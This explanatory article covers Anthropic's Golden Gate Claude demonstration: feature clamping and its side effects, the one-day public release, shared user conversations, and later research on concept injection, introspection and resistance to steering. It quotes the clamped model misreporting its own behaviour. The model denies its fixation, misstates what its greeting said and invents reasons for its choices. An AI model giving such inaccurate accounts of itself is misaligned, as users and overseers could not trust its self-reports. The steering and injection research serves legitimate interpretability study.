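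Anthropic's follow-up study gives some idea of how strong steering affects Claude 3 Sonnet's other abilities. Anthropic steered each of 29 features related to social biases and political views at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model at each setting on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. A test of medical questions gave similar results. Extreme settings sometimes made the model unusable.

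The bridge feature was not one of the 29 features. If it behaves like them, the model that claimed to be a bridge when the feature was clamped to 10 times its maximum was probably also worse at unrelated tasks. Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration doesn't give the strength of the clamp, so the public may have used a different version.

### What a system prompt or fine-tuning would have changed

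A system prompt or fine-tuning could also make a model talk as if it were a bridge, but these methods act on different parts of the model.

A system prompt telling the model to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge enters at the first layer as tokens, and every layer processes them like any other text. Later tokens can draw on them only through attention, which may weight them more or less depending on the rest of the conversation, so a user who objects might persuade the model to stop pretending. The bridge feature would presumably activate on the prompt's words about the bridge only about as strongly as on other text about the bridge.

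The clamp adds the bridge direction to the residual stream at every token, including those in a user's objection, at a strength that no text in the autoencoder's training data produced. The attention layers above it carry information from all these altered streams into the answer. Anthropic listed this as a drawback in its follow-up study, because steering the question as well as the answer may change how the model interprets the question, and said that steering only the response might give cleaner results. The clamp also leaves no instruction in the text, so nothing in the conversation explains why the model keeps mentioning the bridge.

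Clamping the feature leaves the model's weights unchanged, so turning it off immediately restores the ordinary model, although any text about the bridge would remain in the conversation. To fine-tune the model instead, a developer would collect examples of an assistant that talks as if it were a bridge, then slightly adjust weights throughout the network until the model was more likely to produce such answers. The developer chooses the examples but not which internal computations the training changes. In its announcement, Anthropic described the result of fine-tuning as a new black box that modifies the behavior of the old one.

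Clamping is mathematically similar to changing the weights. Wherever the bridge feature has strength 0, the clamp adds the same list of numbers, $40\,\mathbf{d}$ in the example above. A developer could build that list permanently into the middle layer as extra biases, which would count as changing the weights and produce nearly the same behavior. The more important difference is how the developer chooses the change. Anthropic picked a direction whose meaning it had already tested and decided how much of it to add, without showing the model any examples of the behavior.

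Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change". This accurately describes the intervention, which added one direction to the model at a known strength, but the effects of steering are harder to predict. In the follow-up study, Anthropic found that raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a score for age bias by 13 percent, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's choices on immigration questions by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration.

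Overlap between directions is one possible cause. Suppose the bridge feature and a feature for Alcatraz have a cosine similarity of 0.3, again an invented number. Adding 40 units of the bridge direction would then add 12 units to the stream along the Alcatraz direction. If the Alcatraz feature also had a maximum of 4 in the training data, the added amount alone would be three times that maximum, even though nobody had clamped that feature. Clamping one feature can therefore also strengthen others with similar directions, and this effect weakens as the angle between the directions approaches 90 degrees.

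### How much the examples can support

Features often have effects that their labels don't predict, so the close match between the bridge feature's label and its effect is some evidence that the label is accurate. A 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes how two features can be active on the same prompt but connect to entirely different features in later computations, so that only one of them influences the answer. Clamping showed that the bridge feature can influence answers.

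The published exchanges are selected examples. One answer about the model's physical form doesn't show how often the clamped model would claim to be a bridge, or how many other features the team could have clamped with equally clear results. Mowshowitz asked how much of the work was "kind of a demo" and how much showed typical results, and he noticed that the paper's list of limitations didn't address this. The researchers also judged by eye which clamping strengths gave interesting answers, which makes striking examples more likely than fixing the strength in advance would.

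The experiment also gives little evidence about the feature's influence in ordinary use. Aizi listed clamping at 10 times the maximum as one way Anthropic's work avoided the problem of weak activations. At that strength, the feature clearly makes the model write about the bridge, but it may not have a similar effect at a small fraction of its maximum, where Aizi thought most of its activations lie. A more direct test would be to remove the feature when the model processes text that activates it weakly, and measure how the model's predictions change.

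It is also unclear whether the sparse autoencoder was necessary. Researchers had already steered language models with directions that took less computation to find. They averaged a model's activations over texts that contain a concept, then subtracted the average over texts that don't. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with their own in seven cases, using only the one or two examples of each kind that they had needed to find the corresponding feature. They adjusted the strength of each direction by hand, raising it when nothing happened and lowering it when the model wrote nonsense.

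In two of the seven cases, which involved gender bias and agreement, the simpler directions worked as well as the features. Only the features steered the model usefully in the other five, which concerned secrecy, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), errors in code, self-improving AI and the production of methamphetamine. The comparison favored the features because the team included only cases in which feature steering had already succeeded. The bridge was not one of the seven cases. Templeton and colleagues also noted that developers can usually collect far more than one or two examples, in which case the simpler method might match or beat theirs. They expected features to be valuable mainly for revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for, and left a rigorous comparison of steering methods to future work.

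## The one-day public release and what users saw

Anthropic's researchers chose the questions in the laboratory examples and decided which answers to publish. On 23 May 2024, two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic put a clamped version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its website, where the public could ask it anything.

### The release

Roon, who posts about AI on X under that name, wrote that every minute without access to Golden Gate Claude was "a minute wasted". Mowshowitz's roundup, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, includes the message.

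Users opened the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, by clicking a Golden Gate logo on the right side of the page. riceissa (2024), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a whole conversation in *golden gate claude, round 1*. It begins with a greeting that welcomes the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and describes a beautiful spring day with clear views and people out walking, running, biking and taking photos. No message from riceissa precedes the greeting, so the site may have displayed it automatically, though riceissa could also have left out a first message.

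Below the greeting, Anthropic warns that the model is experimental and demonstrates a technique from its recent research. The warning ends, "Don't expect 'reasonable' responses from this model." In riceissa's copy, it follows every reply except the last. In its announcement, Anthropic similarly described the model as only a research demonstration that might behave in unexpected, "even jarring" ways. Users therefore knew that Anthropic had altered the model, and could tell from the name and logo which subject to watch for.

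Anthropic said it wanted to let people see what its interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, could do. The company argued that its ability to find and alter features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand language models. It added that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception, and that further work of this kind could help make models safer.

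The blogger Scott Alexander put it more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024), calling the model a temporary feature meant to promote the paper. Anthropic's later information sheet for business customers, *Unlocking AI understanding*, presents the episode as a possible step toward giving users much more power to steer AI models. These purposes are compatible, and none required the model to be useful.

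Anthropic withdrew the model after about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison blogged about it on 24 May, then added an update saying that it seemed to be gone, roughly 24 hours after its release. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), posted on 28 May, says the model was available for "a few days". That is probably a loose recollection, since Willison's estimate from the time matches Anthropic's own.

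### What Anthropic left out of its announcement

The announcement gives no clamping strength, so the public version may not have used the laboratory's 10 times the maximum.

In one exchange, riceissa asked the model who it was, and it said it was Claude, a computer program with no physical form but a particular fascination for the bridge. This was milder than the laboratory answer in which the model claimed to be the bridge. A weaker clamp, the different question, or chance could explain the difference, since token selection usually involves some randomness.

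Anthropic also did not say how many people used the model, how many conversations they had, or how often the bridge came up. It did not explain in the announcement who had proposed the demonstration or, if engineers started only after the paper came out, how they built it into a live website in two days.

The clamping formula suggests that the change to the model was small. The service didn't need to run the whole autoencoder, only to use the bridge feature's direction and encoder weights ($D$ numbers each), its bias (one number) and the chosen strength. The arithmetic for each token would be trivial compared with what the model already does. This is only an inference from the published method, and connecting such a change to a public chat service may have been harder than making it.

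### The bridge in ordinary answers

The model's fixation on the bridge harmed its answers least when a request had many acceptable answers and the model chose one involving the bridge. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how to spend ten dollars and the model suggests driving across the bridge and paying the toll, which is a valid answer, though an odd one for someone who lives far away.

Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The name was a good one, but the explanation attributed the bridge's features to the pelican. Orange might describe a pelican's bill, but only the bridge has suspension cables. Willison quoted only the first suggestion, and the rest of the list may have been ordinary.

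The bridge fit even more easily into stories. According to Anthropic, a user who asked for a love story would get a tale about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The request doesn't specify who should be in love, so the bridge can be a character and the response still fulfills it. The bridge could also be the setting, as in the greeting that riceissa saved, where the model talks like a guide standing in front of it.

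Willison's other published request was for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The answer looks like a recipe, with a title, seven ingredients and seven numbered steps. The ingredients include flour, sugar, chocolate chips and peanuts, but also a gallon of seawater and a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks", for which the cook may substitute other bricks.

In the first step, the cook dissolves salt in warm water and then lets the fog roll in over the bridge. The second mixes the flour and sugar with moisture from the fog. In the third, the cook lays a length of the bridge out flat and makes bricks from the dough. The fourth is a trip over the bridge and back by hot air balloon or helicopter, which will supposedly help keep the bridge orange. The cook then melts chocolate in seawater and pours it over the "bridge/brick combination". According to the recipe, pedestrians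 will still be able to walk along the bridge once it has dried.

The word "pretzel" appears only in the opening line and the title. The last step calls the dish a "chocolate covered Golden Gate Bridge experience", and no step involves shaping a pretzel or using an oven. This drift fits the idea that the model's own words add to the effect of the clamp. But the first ingredient already mentions the bridge, so if this was a new conversation, the clamp changed the subject with almost no influence from earlier text.

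The recipe also includes San Francisco scenery, with fog in three of the seven steps and chocolate that combines with "salty ocean air". The recipe mentions the bridge too, but the model could also produce this imagery without mentioning it. In the conversation that riceissa saved, the user challenged the model not to mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for ten responses, then asked how it was doing. The model replied that the low-hanging fog had worried it that morning, that the day had turned sunny, and that it had the invigorating feeling of marine winds blowing through the bay area.

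That reply is weak evidence against one doubt about the laboratory results, that the clamp might only make the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely. A preference for three words wouldn't obviously produce mentions of fog and sea wind when the model was avoiding those words. The clamped direction may instead represent a broader idea of the place, or overlap with the directions of related features. But the greeting had already mentioned fog and the bay, so the model could have been continuing its own earlier theme. Even an unclamped model might hint at a forbidden subject as a joke.

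### The cost to usefulness

In these examples, the model did better when the request left more open. It could name a pelican or write a love story because the bridge fits into almost any name or plot. It could not write the pretzel recipe because it could only include the bridge by replacing the pretzels.

The model had even more trouble when asked to leave out the bridge, as in riceissa's game. It first misunderstood the rule and offered to play with "other landmarks and monuments instead". After riceissa explained again, it followed the rule for one reply, the one about fog and wind. In the next reply it mentioned San Francisco's landmarks and "the massive bridge".

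The model began the second round by promising to be extra careful not to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which itself broke the rule. When riceissa then asked where it was, the model declined to answer because that would involve discussing "the iconic bridge". It offered a bright orange color and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. In the third round, it placed itself on the Pacific coastline, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. The bridge crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay, so nobody on the nearby ocean coast would see it to the west.

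The model was still coherent, though. It remembered that a game was in progress, conceded each round when riceissa objected, and agreed to try again. It could restate the instruction fairly accurately but had trouble carrying it out.

The conversation has 15 replies, counting the greeting. Eight contain the bridge's full name, six others refer to it in different words, and only the reply about the fog doesn't mention it. This rate isn't representative of ordinary requests, because many of riceissa's messages named the bridge or San Francisco, and an unaltered model would also have mentioned them in some of its replies.

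A member of the UCSF NeuroAI Lab who tried the model described a similar mixture of fluency and error. The lab member collected answers from personal chats and from X, presented them to Claude 3 Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked for a diagnosis. Claude 3 Opus listed preserved grammar and fluency, semantic paraphasias (wrong words related in meaning to the right ones), and perseveration (repeatedly returning to the bridge after the topic had changed).

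The diagnosis means little, because the prompt had already established that the patient had dementia and Claude 3 Opus only had to pick a type. The list does describe Willison's recipe well. The recipe consists of grammatical instructions with ordinary cooking verbs, but many of the nouns are wrong.

Other users had the same complaint. In an exchange that *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reproduces, a user called Jskf wrote that the clamp "breaks the model too much". Jskf thought it made the model misread questions as well as steering answers toward the bridge, and wished Anthropic had provided a slider for the clamped value. Jonathan Mannhart agreed that the model wasn't useful as it stood and thought Anthropic had intended this. He had still enjoyed it, and he found it motivating to talk to a model so excited about its subject. He expected that a slider would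 make it useful at least to people who wanted to learn about the Golden Gate Bridge.

The slider would test whether a weaker clamp could preserve the model's enthusiasm without keeping it from understanding questions correctly. Anthropic's exam results for 29 other features make this plausible, but exam scores don't measure whether a moderately clamped model would still be fun to use.

None of the public examples here is a task with a checkable right answer, such as a sum or a translation. Such tasks would have been the best way to measure how much the clamp impaired the model's performance. A wrong answer to a sum that also mentioned the bridge would show that the clamp had disturbed the calculation, while a correct answer followed by a remark about the bridge would show that the clamp had mostly changed the surrounding conversation. We can't distinguish these effects in the pretzel recipe,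 because the mention of the bridge is itself the error.

### Shared conversations as evidence

People share what is funny or strange. Willison published two answers. The UCSF lab member "curated" examples from private chats and added others that users had already chosen to post on X, so the examples from X were selected twice.

Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrote 1,000 answers and 100 of them went as badly wrong as the recipe. If users shared half of those but only 2 percent of the rest, they would share 50 disastrous answers and 18 milder ones. Disastrous answers would make up nearly three quarters of what other people saw, but only a tenth of what the model wrote. Answers that didn't mention the bridge would hardly circulate, because they would look like ordinary output from Claude.

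Descriptions of how often the bridge appeared are vague. Anthropic's announcement said that replies to "most queries" start to mention it. The later information sheet said the model raised it in response to "almost any query", and Astral Codex Ten said the model tried to work it into every answer. Their shared claim that the bridge came up very often is believable because many people noticed it independently. But none of them gives a count, so it's unclear whether the bridge appeared in 70 percent of replies or 99 percent.

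Complete conversations are better evidence than excerpts because they include the dull replies and show the earlier text, which can influence later replies. Willison didn't specify whether he asked about the pelican and the pretzels in the same conversation. If he did, and the pelican came first, the Golden Gate Bridge was already in the text when the model wrote its recipe, and the clamp is slightly less responsible for the bricks. Readers can check the earlier text in riceissa's conversation, but it is only one conversation, by a user who was deliberately testing the model's weak point.

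These users also published no answers from the unmodified model to the same requests, although the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet was publicly available at the time. The missing comparison matters little for the recipe, since an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to recommend bricks, but it matters more for subtler behavior. In four of the 15 replies that riceissa saved, the model tells the user "you're absolutely right", once while denying what the user had just pointed out. That could be confusion caused by the clamp or the habitual agreeableness of chat models, which the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet might have shown in the same places.

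Even a side-by-side comparison would have needed repeating, because the same request can produce different answers. A second request for the pretzel recipe might have produced a usable one with a remark about the view. A proper test would send a fixed set of requests to both versions many times and have judges score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Outsiders had about a day to run such a test. They never had access to the clamped model's weights or the autoencoder, and they have been unable to test the model since Anthropic withdrew it.

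## What the model said about itself and its fixation

We know what the public version of Golden Gate Claude said about itself only from conversations that users saved or described. Some users asked it who it was or why it kept bringing up the bridge. Its answers contradict one another, and several are plainly false.

### Claude or the bridge

In Anthropic's laboratory example, the clamped model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) took this literally and wrote that the model "thinks it is the physical bridge". He was summarizing Anthropic's research in that passage, and the evidence that the public version made the same claim is second-hand.

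That evidence comes from the mock medical interview that the UCSF NeuroAI Lab gave to Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus listed "lack of insight" among the symptoms, saying that the patient failed to recognize its identity as an AI and believed it had a physical form as the bridge. Presumably, at least one answer in the interview made that claim. But some of the examples came from X, where people may also have been sharing Anthropic's laboratory answer. This is a real possibility because the phrase "physical form" closely matches Anthropic's question.

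In the conversation that riceissa saved on 24 May, the model never claimed to be the bridge. The user asked "who are you?" twice, and both times the model said it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, with no physical form. It added a strange detail each time, first saying it could "perceive the world around me" and then offering to recreate San Francisco's landmarks through its "software and sensors". When riceissa asked where it was, it described sea air and passing cargo ships, as if it had a view of the bridge, although it had earlier said that it lived in the cloud as computer code. In its last reply, it promised never to tire of admiring the bridge, referring to "her beauty".

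The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. "Who are you?" calls for a name, and Anthropic's training makes "Claude" extremely likely. Once the model has written "My name is", the clamp would have to overcome that training to produce anything else. "What is your physical form?" calls for an object, but the ordinary model answers that it has no physical form, so no object other than the bridge is a likely answer. In the saved conversation, the scenery was most vivid when riceissa asked about location, which fits this explanation because an AI model has no ordinary answer to that question either.

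The greeting may also have mattered, because it describes the bridge from the outside, as a guide would, and the model's later replies keep that point of view. If Anthropic's site also used a system prompt that named the model, that would have made the answer "Claude" more likely. A weaker clamp or chance could also have contributed, and only Anthropic could run the repeated trials needed to separate these causes.

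### The conversation that riceissa saved

After the model introduced itself, riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge. The model denied having "any particular obsession or fixation" and said its role was to provide information about notable landmarks like the Golden Gate Bridge. This resembles an ordinary chatbot's account of its job, except for the focus on landmarks.

When riceissa asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, the model denied doing so and called the impression an "illusion", explaining that the bridge was the first image it was using for San Francisco. It said its first reply had not mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and had only described views of "the iconic bridge", and that in its second reply it had decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco.

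Both statements are wrong. The greeting welcomes the user to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, and the second reply places the model in the cloud. The error about the greeting is more revealing because the model's phrase "views of the iconic bridge" also appears in the greeting. The greeting was therefore almost certainly in the text the model was processing, and the model misreported it anyway.

The model contradicted itself about control in the same reply. It said it had no control over which images represent San Francisco, then offered to stop mentioning the bridge if riceissa wanted. In the game that followed, the model agreed to avoid the subject and lost three times. After the first loss, it said it couldn't resist mentioning the city. It also said that, having failed, it would stop trying to avoid the subject and be "more obedient going forward", although riceissa had asked it to avoid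 the subject.

In the second round, the model said it was nowhere near San Francisco. When riceissa asked why it had brought up the city, it answered that it had not yet mentioned San Francisco in that round. When told it had lost again, it said that avoiding the bridge was "harder than I expected". After the third loss it wrote "laughs heartily" and said that it clearly could not resist and should embrace the bridge instead.

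The model's answers seem to have depended on how riceissa phrased each message. It denied the behavior all three times riceissa asked *why* it was obsessed or kept mentioning the subject, and agreed all three times riceissa stated that it had just broken the rule. The conversation can look like a move from denial to acceptance, but one of the denials came after the first admission, so the model had not reached a lasting conclusion about itself. A model that tends to dispute the premise of a question and accept a flat accusation would write all six replies even if it did not monitor its own behavior. The model never pointed out a slip before riceissa did.

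### Corrections that nobody requested

In a few other conversations the model did interrupt itself. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes one. A user asked for an apple pie recipe that specifically left out the bridge. The model got through several steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It began the next paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over".

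The model then said there was no valid way for it "to build a mental picture" of making an apple pie while leaving out the Golden Gate Bridge. It added, "They don't actually go together." This explanation is hard to follow, because if pies and bridges don't go together, leaving the bridge out of a recipe should be easy.

Other users posted similar answers. In one, the model wrote that it had got turned around and would give the real facts about Apple, the technology company. It then wrote that Apple was founded in 1937, the year the bridge opened, and originally made products like the Golden Gate Bridge. In another, it named Narendra Modi as president of the United States, called this incorrect, and wrote that he was president of India (he is the prime minister). A few lines later, it wrote that he governed the San Francisco area during the bridge's construction.

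Each of these corrections directly follows a visible mistake, and none fixes the problem. The model could apparently identify a mistake after writing it, but it still made another of the same kind. The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* observes that Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge at inappropriate moments but did not maneuver conversations toward it in order to talk about it as much as possible. The apologies support this, since a model with that goal would have little reason to apologize for mentioning the bridge.

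### What could lie behind the answers

When the model wrote that it could not resist mentioning the bridge, it may have been inferring this from its earlier replies, which stay in the conversation and show the fixation. If so, the model would have nothing to report until the bridge had come up. The ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet should also reach the same conclusion if shown the transcript and asked what was wrong with the model that wrote it.

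The model may instead have made up a story that sounded right. Language models learn from many texts in which people explain themselves, and can produce an explanation that has no connection to what it supposedly explains. If that happened here, we would expect the model's reports to follow the user's framing, change from reply to reply, and include false details. Scientific American describes a case in which Claude gave a wrong account of its own arithmetic. Researchers found that it did simple math by a process quite unlike the one schools teach, but when they asked how it had solved an equation, it gave the textbook method.

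A third possibility is that the model had some access to its altered state. The layers above the clamp might have detected that the bridge direction was unusually strong, and this might have influenced what the model said about itself. If so, the model wouldn't need the transcript to notice something odd, so it should be able to report it before writing anything about the bridge. It should also report nothing odd when the clamp is off.

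These processes can occur together, but the public conversations are evidence only for the two that don't require inner access. riceissa's conversation contains invented decisions and false claims about visible text, as the story account predicts. The apple pie correction came after the sentence it corrected, as it would if the model were reading its own output. The absence of an earlier warning doesn't rule out inner access, because hardly anyone could have observed one. If every conversation on the site opened with the same greeting as riceissa's, the text already mentioned the bridge before the user's first question.

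### Injecting a concept and asking about it

According to *Transformer*, Golden Gate Claude sometimes recognized that its behavior was odd, which made Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey wonder whether a model could also detect the internal cause. He tested this with concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). He added a concept's direction to a model's activations, much as Anthropic had done with the bridge, and asked the model whether it noticed.

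Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the model must register the fact about its state before putting it into words. As an example that fails the third condition, he describes a model that researchers have steered to obsess about a concept and that recognizes its obsession after a few sentences. The apple pie conversation fits this example, or at least nothing in it shows more than that.

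The last condition also affects how we should read "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then leads it to add "love". The sentence is true, but the model recognized nothing about itself until it had finished writing. The laboratory answer may have arisen in the same way, in which case it tells us little about what the model took itself to be.

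To avoid this problem, Lindsey asked a question that the model could not answer just by being pushed toward the injected concept. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, and asked it to say whether it detected one. Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but doesn't obviously make it more likely to say "yes, I detect an injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the detection before mentioning the concept.

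He prepared the directions from 50 randomly chosen words. For each word, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [word]", then subtracted the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the Claude models Anthropic had released to customers never claimed to detect one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, which is still far below the 20 percent success rate.

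Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. Injected concepts might make a model more inclined to say yes, so he tried them with unrelated questions to which the normal answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. It might also have claimed a detection only to get a chance to talk about the concept, so in another version he told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18 percent of 50 trials. Random directions, which represent no particular concept, had to be injected more strongly and led to detections in only 9 of 100 trials.

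This is good evidence that a language model can sometimes detect a change to its activations without first seeing the effects in its own output. It is much weaker evidence about Golden Gate Claude, because users did not tell the public model that someone might be manipulating its activations. When Lindsey left out that explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Opus 4.1 also did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", whereas a bridge is a concrete object.

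Claude 3 Sonnet was one of the nine models in the study. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released about a year or more after the bridge demonstration, did best, and the less sophisticated models did much worse, according to Transformer. VentureBeat reports that at high injection strengths the injected concept consumed the models, which the researchers called "brain damage". A model that suggests pouring chocolate over a bridge seems closer to that condition than to Opus 4.1 at moderate strengths, when it noticed an injection and could still discuss it.

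### Why the model may have taken the mentions for its own

Another of Lindsey's experiments may explain the line about deciding to be whimsical. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

Lindsey then injected the direction for "bread" into the activations on the text *before* the reply. The model accepted the word as intentional more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the same direction after the reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by comparing the word with its earlier activations, and an experimenter can make that judgment wrong by altering them.

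Golden Gate Claude's clamp applied this kind of tampering at every token, including those before each mention of the bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet made a similar comparison, the bridge would always have seemed like something it had been about to say. We would then expect it to treat the mentions as its own choice and give a reason when asked, as it did with riceissa.

There are two difficulties with this. First, Lindsey found the effect most strongly in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it depended on which layer received the injection. Second, Golden Gate Claude sometimes disowned its words, as in the apple pie recipe. But there the user had forbidden any mention of the bridge, so the model could recognize the error by comparing its sentence with the request, regardless of its earlier activations.

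### What models detect

Later studies have largely confirmed that models can detect an injection but have disagreed about what that means. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports moderate detection rates and no false positives in models whose weights are public. It traces the ability to two groups of features. The first group, in the layers soon after the injection, responds to disturbances in many different directions and suppresses the second, which otherwise produces the answer "no." So the trained model denies an injection unless the evidence is strong enough to suppress that answer. Base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, lack this circuit.

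A default of this sort would explain why false alarms are so rare. It could also explain Golden Gate Claude's first denial. "I don't have any particular obsession" may just be what a trained assistant says about itself by default, and the clamp may not have activated whatever would have overridden that default. However, nobody has looked for the circuit in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a question about obsession differs from one about injected thoughts.

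Detecting a disturbance is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment in large open models and found that the models could detect an injected concept even when they couldn't reliably name it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. So although Golden Gate Claude always named the right obsession, it didn't necessarily have any insight, because Anthropic had made the bridge the easiest thing for it to name.

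*Can LLMs Introspect* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately and asks whether they do so by representing their own states as states. A model might instead be sensitive only to irregularity and report that something is irregular, much as a reader can stumble over a misprint without learning anything about their own mind. Lindsey's fourth condition requires a representation of the state, and he acknowledged that he had not demonstrated one directly.

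*Latent Introspection* (2026) ruled out a model's own output as a clue to the injected concept more thoroughly than a conversation can. The study injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed earlier text, and switched the injection off before the model wrote anything. The model could still detect the injection. Golden Gate Claude was not tested this way, because its clamp stayed on while it wrote.

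Training can make a model much better at noticing steering. *Can LLMs Introspect* cites work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a similar Qwen model for this task and reached 95.5 percent detection with no false positives. Such training may install a new mechanism for that one task, so the result is weak evidence about a model like Claude 3 Sonnet that never received it.

### Recovering while the steering is still on

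The apple pie recipe resembles results from steering research more closely than those from the injection studies. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to steer open models toward irrelevant topics. Sometimes the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering continued. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly 3.8 percent of the time, and smaller models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families did it less often.

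Nobody counted how often Golden Gate Claude interrupted itself, but a similar rate, about once in every 26 answers, would fit what users posted. A busy day of public use would then produce plenty of "whoops" moments to share, while most users would see a model that carried on about the bridge. Transformer likewise describes the model as mostly unaware of its own strangeness, with occasional exceptions.

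McKenzie and colleagues searched for features that behaved differently in on-topic and off-topic text and identified 26 that seemed to be involved. Setting these to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 percent, so they account for only part of the behavior. The researchers also distinguished detection from the resistance that follows. Once a model has restarted, its new on-topic words could help keep it on topic, but they found that this did not fully explain the resistance.

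A steered model that restarts has already written something off-topic, so it may only have noticed the bad sentence. Its resistance shows that it can evaluate its output and partly counteract the steering. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model perceives the steering itself. Llama also recovered better than Golden Gate Claude, which said "let me start over" and then declared the task impossible. Anthropic's clamp may have been too strong to counteract, or Claude 3 Sonnet may have been worse at recovering.

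### States that a model can report

In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Gurnee and colleagues about which of its internal states Claude can put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes the paper's main finding as a reportable part of the activations in a band of intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Their work was inspired by a neuroscience theory that the brain makes information available to many processes through a shared "workspace".

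Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a later demonstration in which researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Anthropic concluded that Claude can activate concepts in its J-space that are unrelated to what it is writing. Lindsey had found something similar in 2025 by telling models to think about aquariums. When he told them *not* to think about aquariums, they represented the word less strongly, but still more strongly than when he didn't mention it.

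This is almost the opposite of how Golden Gate Claude behaved. The newer model could represent the bridge in its activations without writing about it, but the clamped model could not avoid mentioning the bridge even when riceissa made a game of avoiding it. A model instructed to think about the bridge can still reduce the concept's strength before the last layer, as Lindsey saw Opus 4.1 do, whereas the clamp restored the concept to full strength on every token.

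If the clamped direction lay in a part of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that the model could report on, it could presumably have reported that it was thinking about the bridge. That doesn't mean it could have identified where the thought came from. A request to think about a bridge would explain the thought, but the clamp left no such request in the text. Even a good report of the model's active concepts would not have contained the explanation a user asked for. A collection of outside commentaries on the paper, with contributions from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The paper's demonstrations concern newer versions of Claude, so whether Claude 3 Sonnet had a comparable workspace remains unknown.

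### Whether the apparent distress mattered

Some users found the model uncomfortable to watch. One offered it rewards for leaving out the bridge, threatened it with severe punishment for mentioning it, and told it to check its answers as it wrote. When asked to list the countries of the European Union, the model listed counties near the bridge, noted the mistake, and repeatedly tried again with the same result. The user wrote that it would suffer a lot on some topics and compared it to an addict who understands the problem but can't stop. The user disliked attributing human qualities to language models but still found the struggle hard to watch.

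The case for taking this seriously is that the model could state the rule, recognize that it had broken it and try again, yet still fail. People who behave like that are usually frustrated. A model that produced only nonsense would not have given the impression of a struggle. Transformer also called some of the output "frustrated" and saw in it a hint of "something like fleeting self-awareness".

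Another user who enjoyed the contradictions suggested instead that the model may have been reproducing how people in its training text behave when caught contradicting themselves, and wondered what it would do if that text contained no examples of human defensiveness. This explanation is plausible because the model's expressions of distress depended heavily on the setting. The model seemed desperate when threatened with punishment. In riceissa's game, which involved no threats, it failed just as persistently but called the experience "a fun exercise". The clamp was presumably the same in both conversations, so the difference in tone came mainly from what the users wrote.

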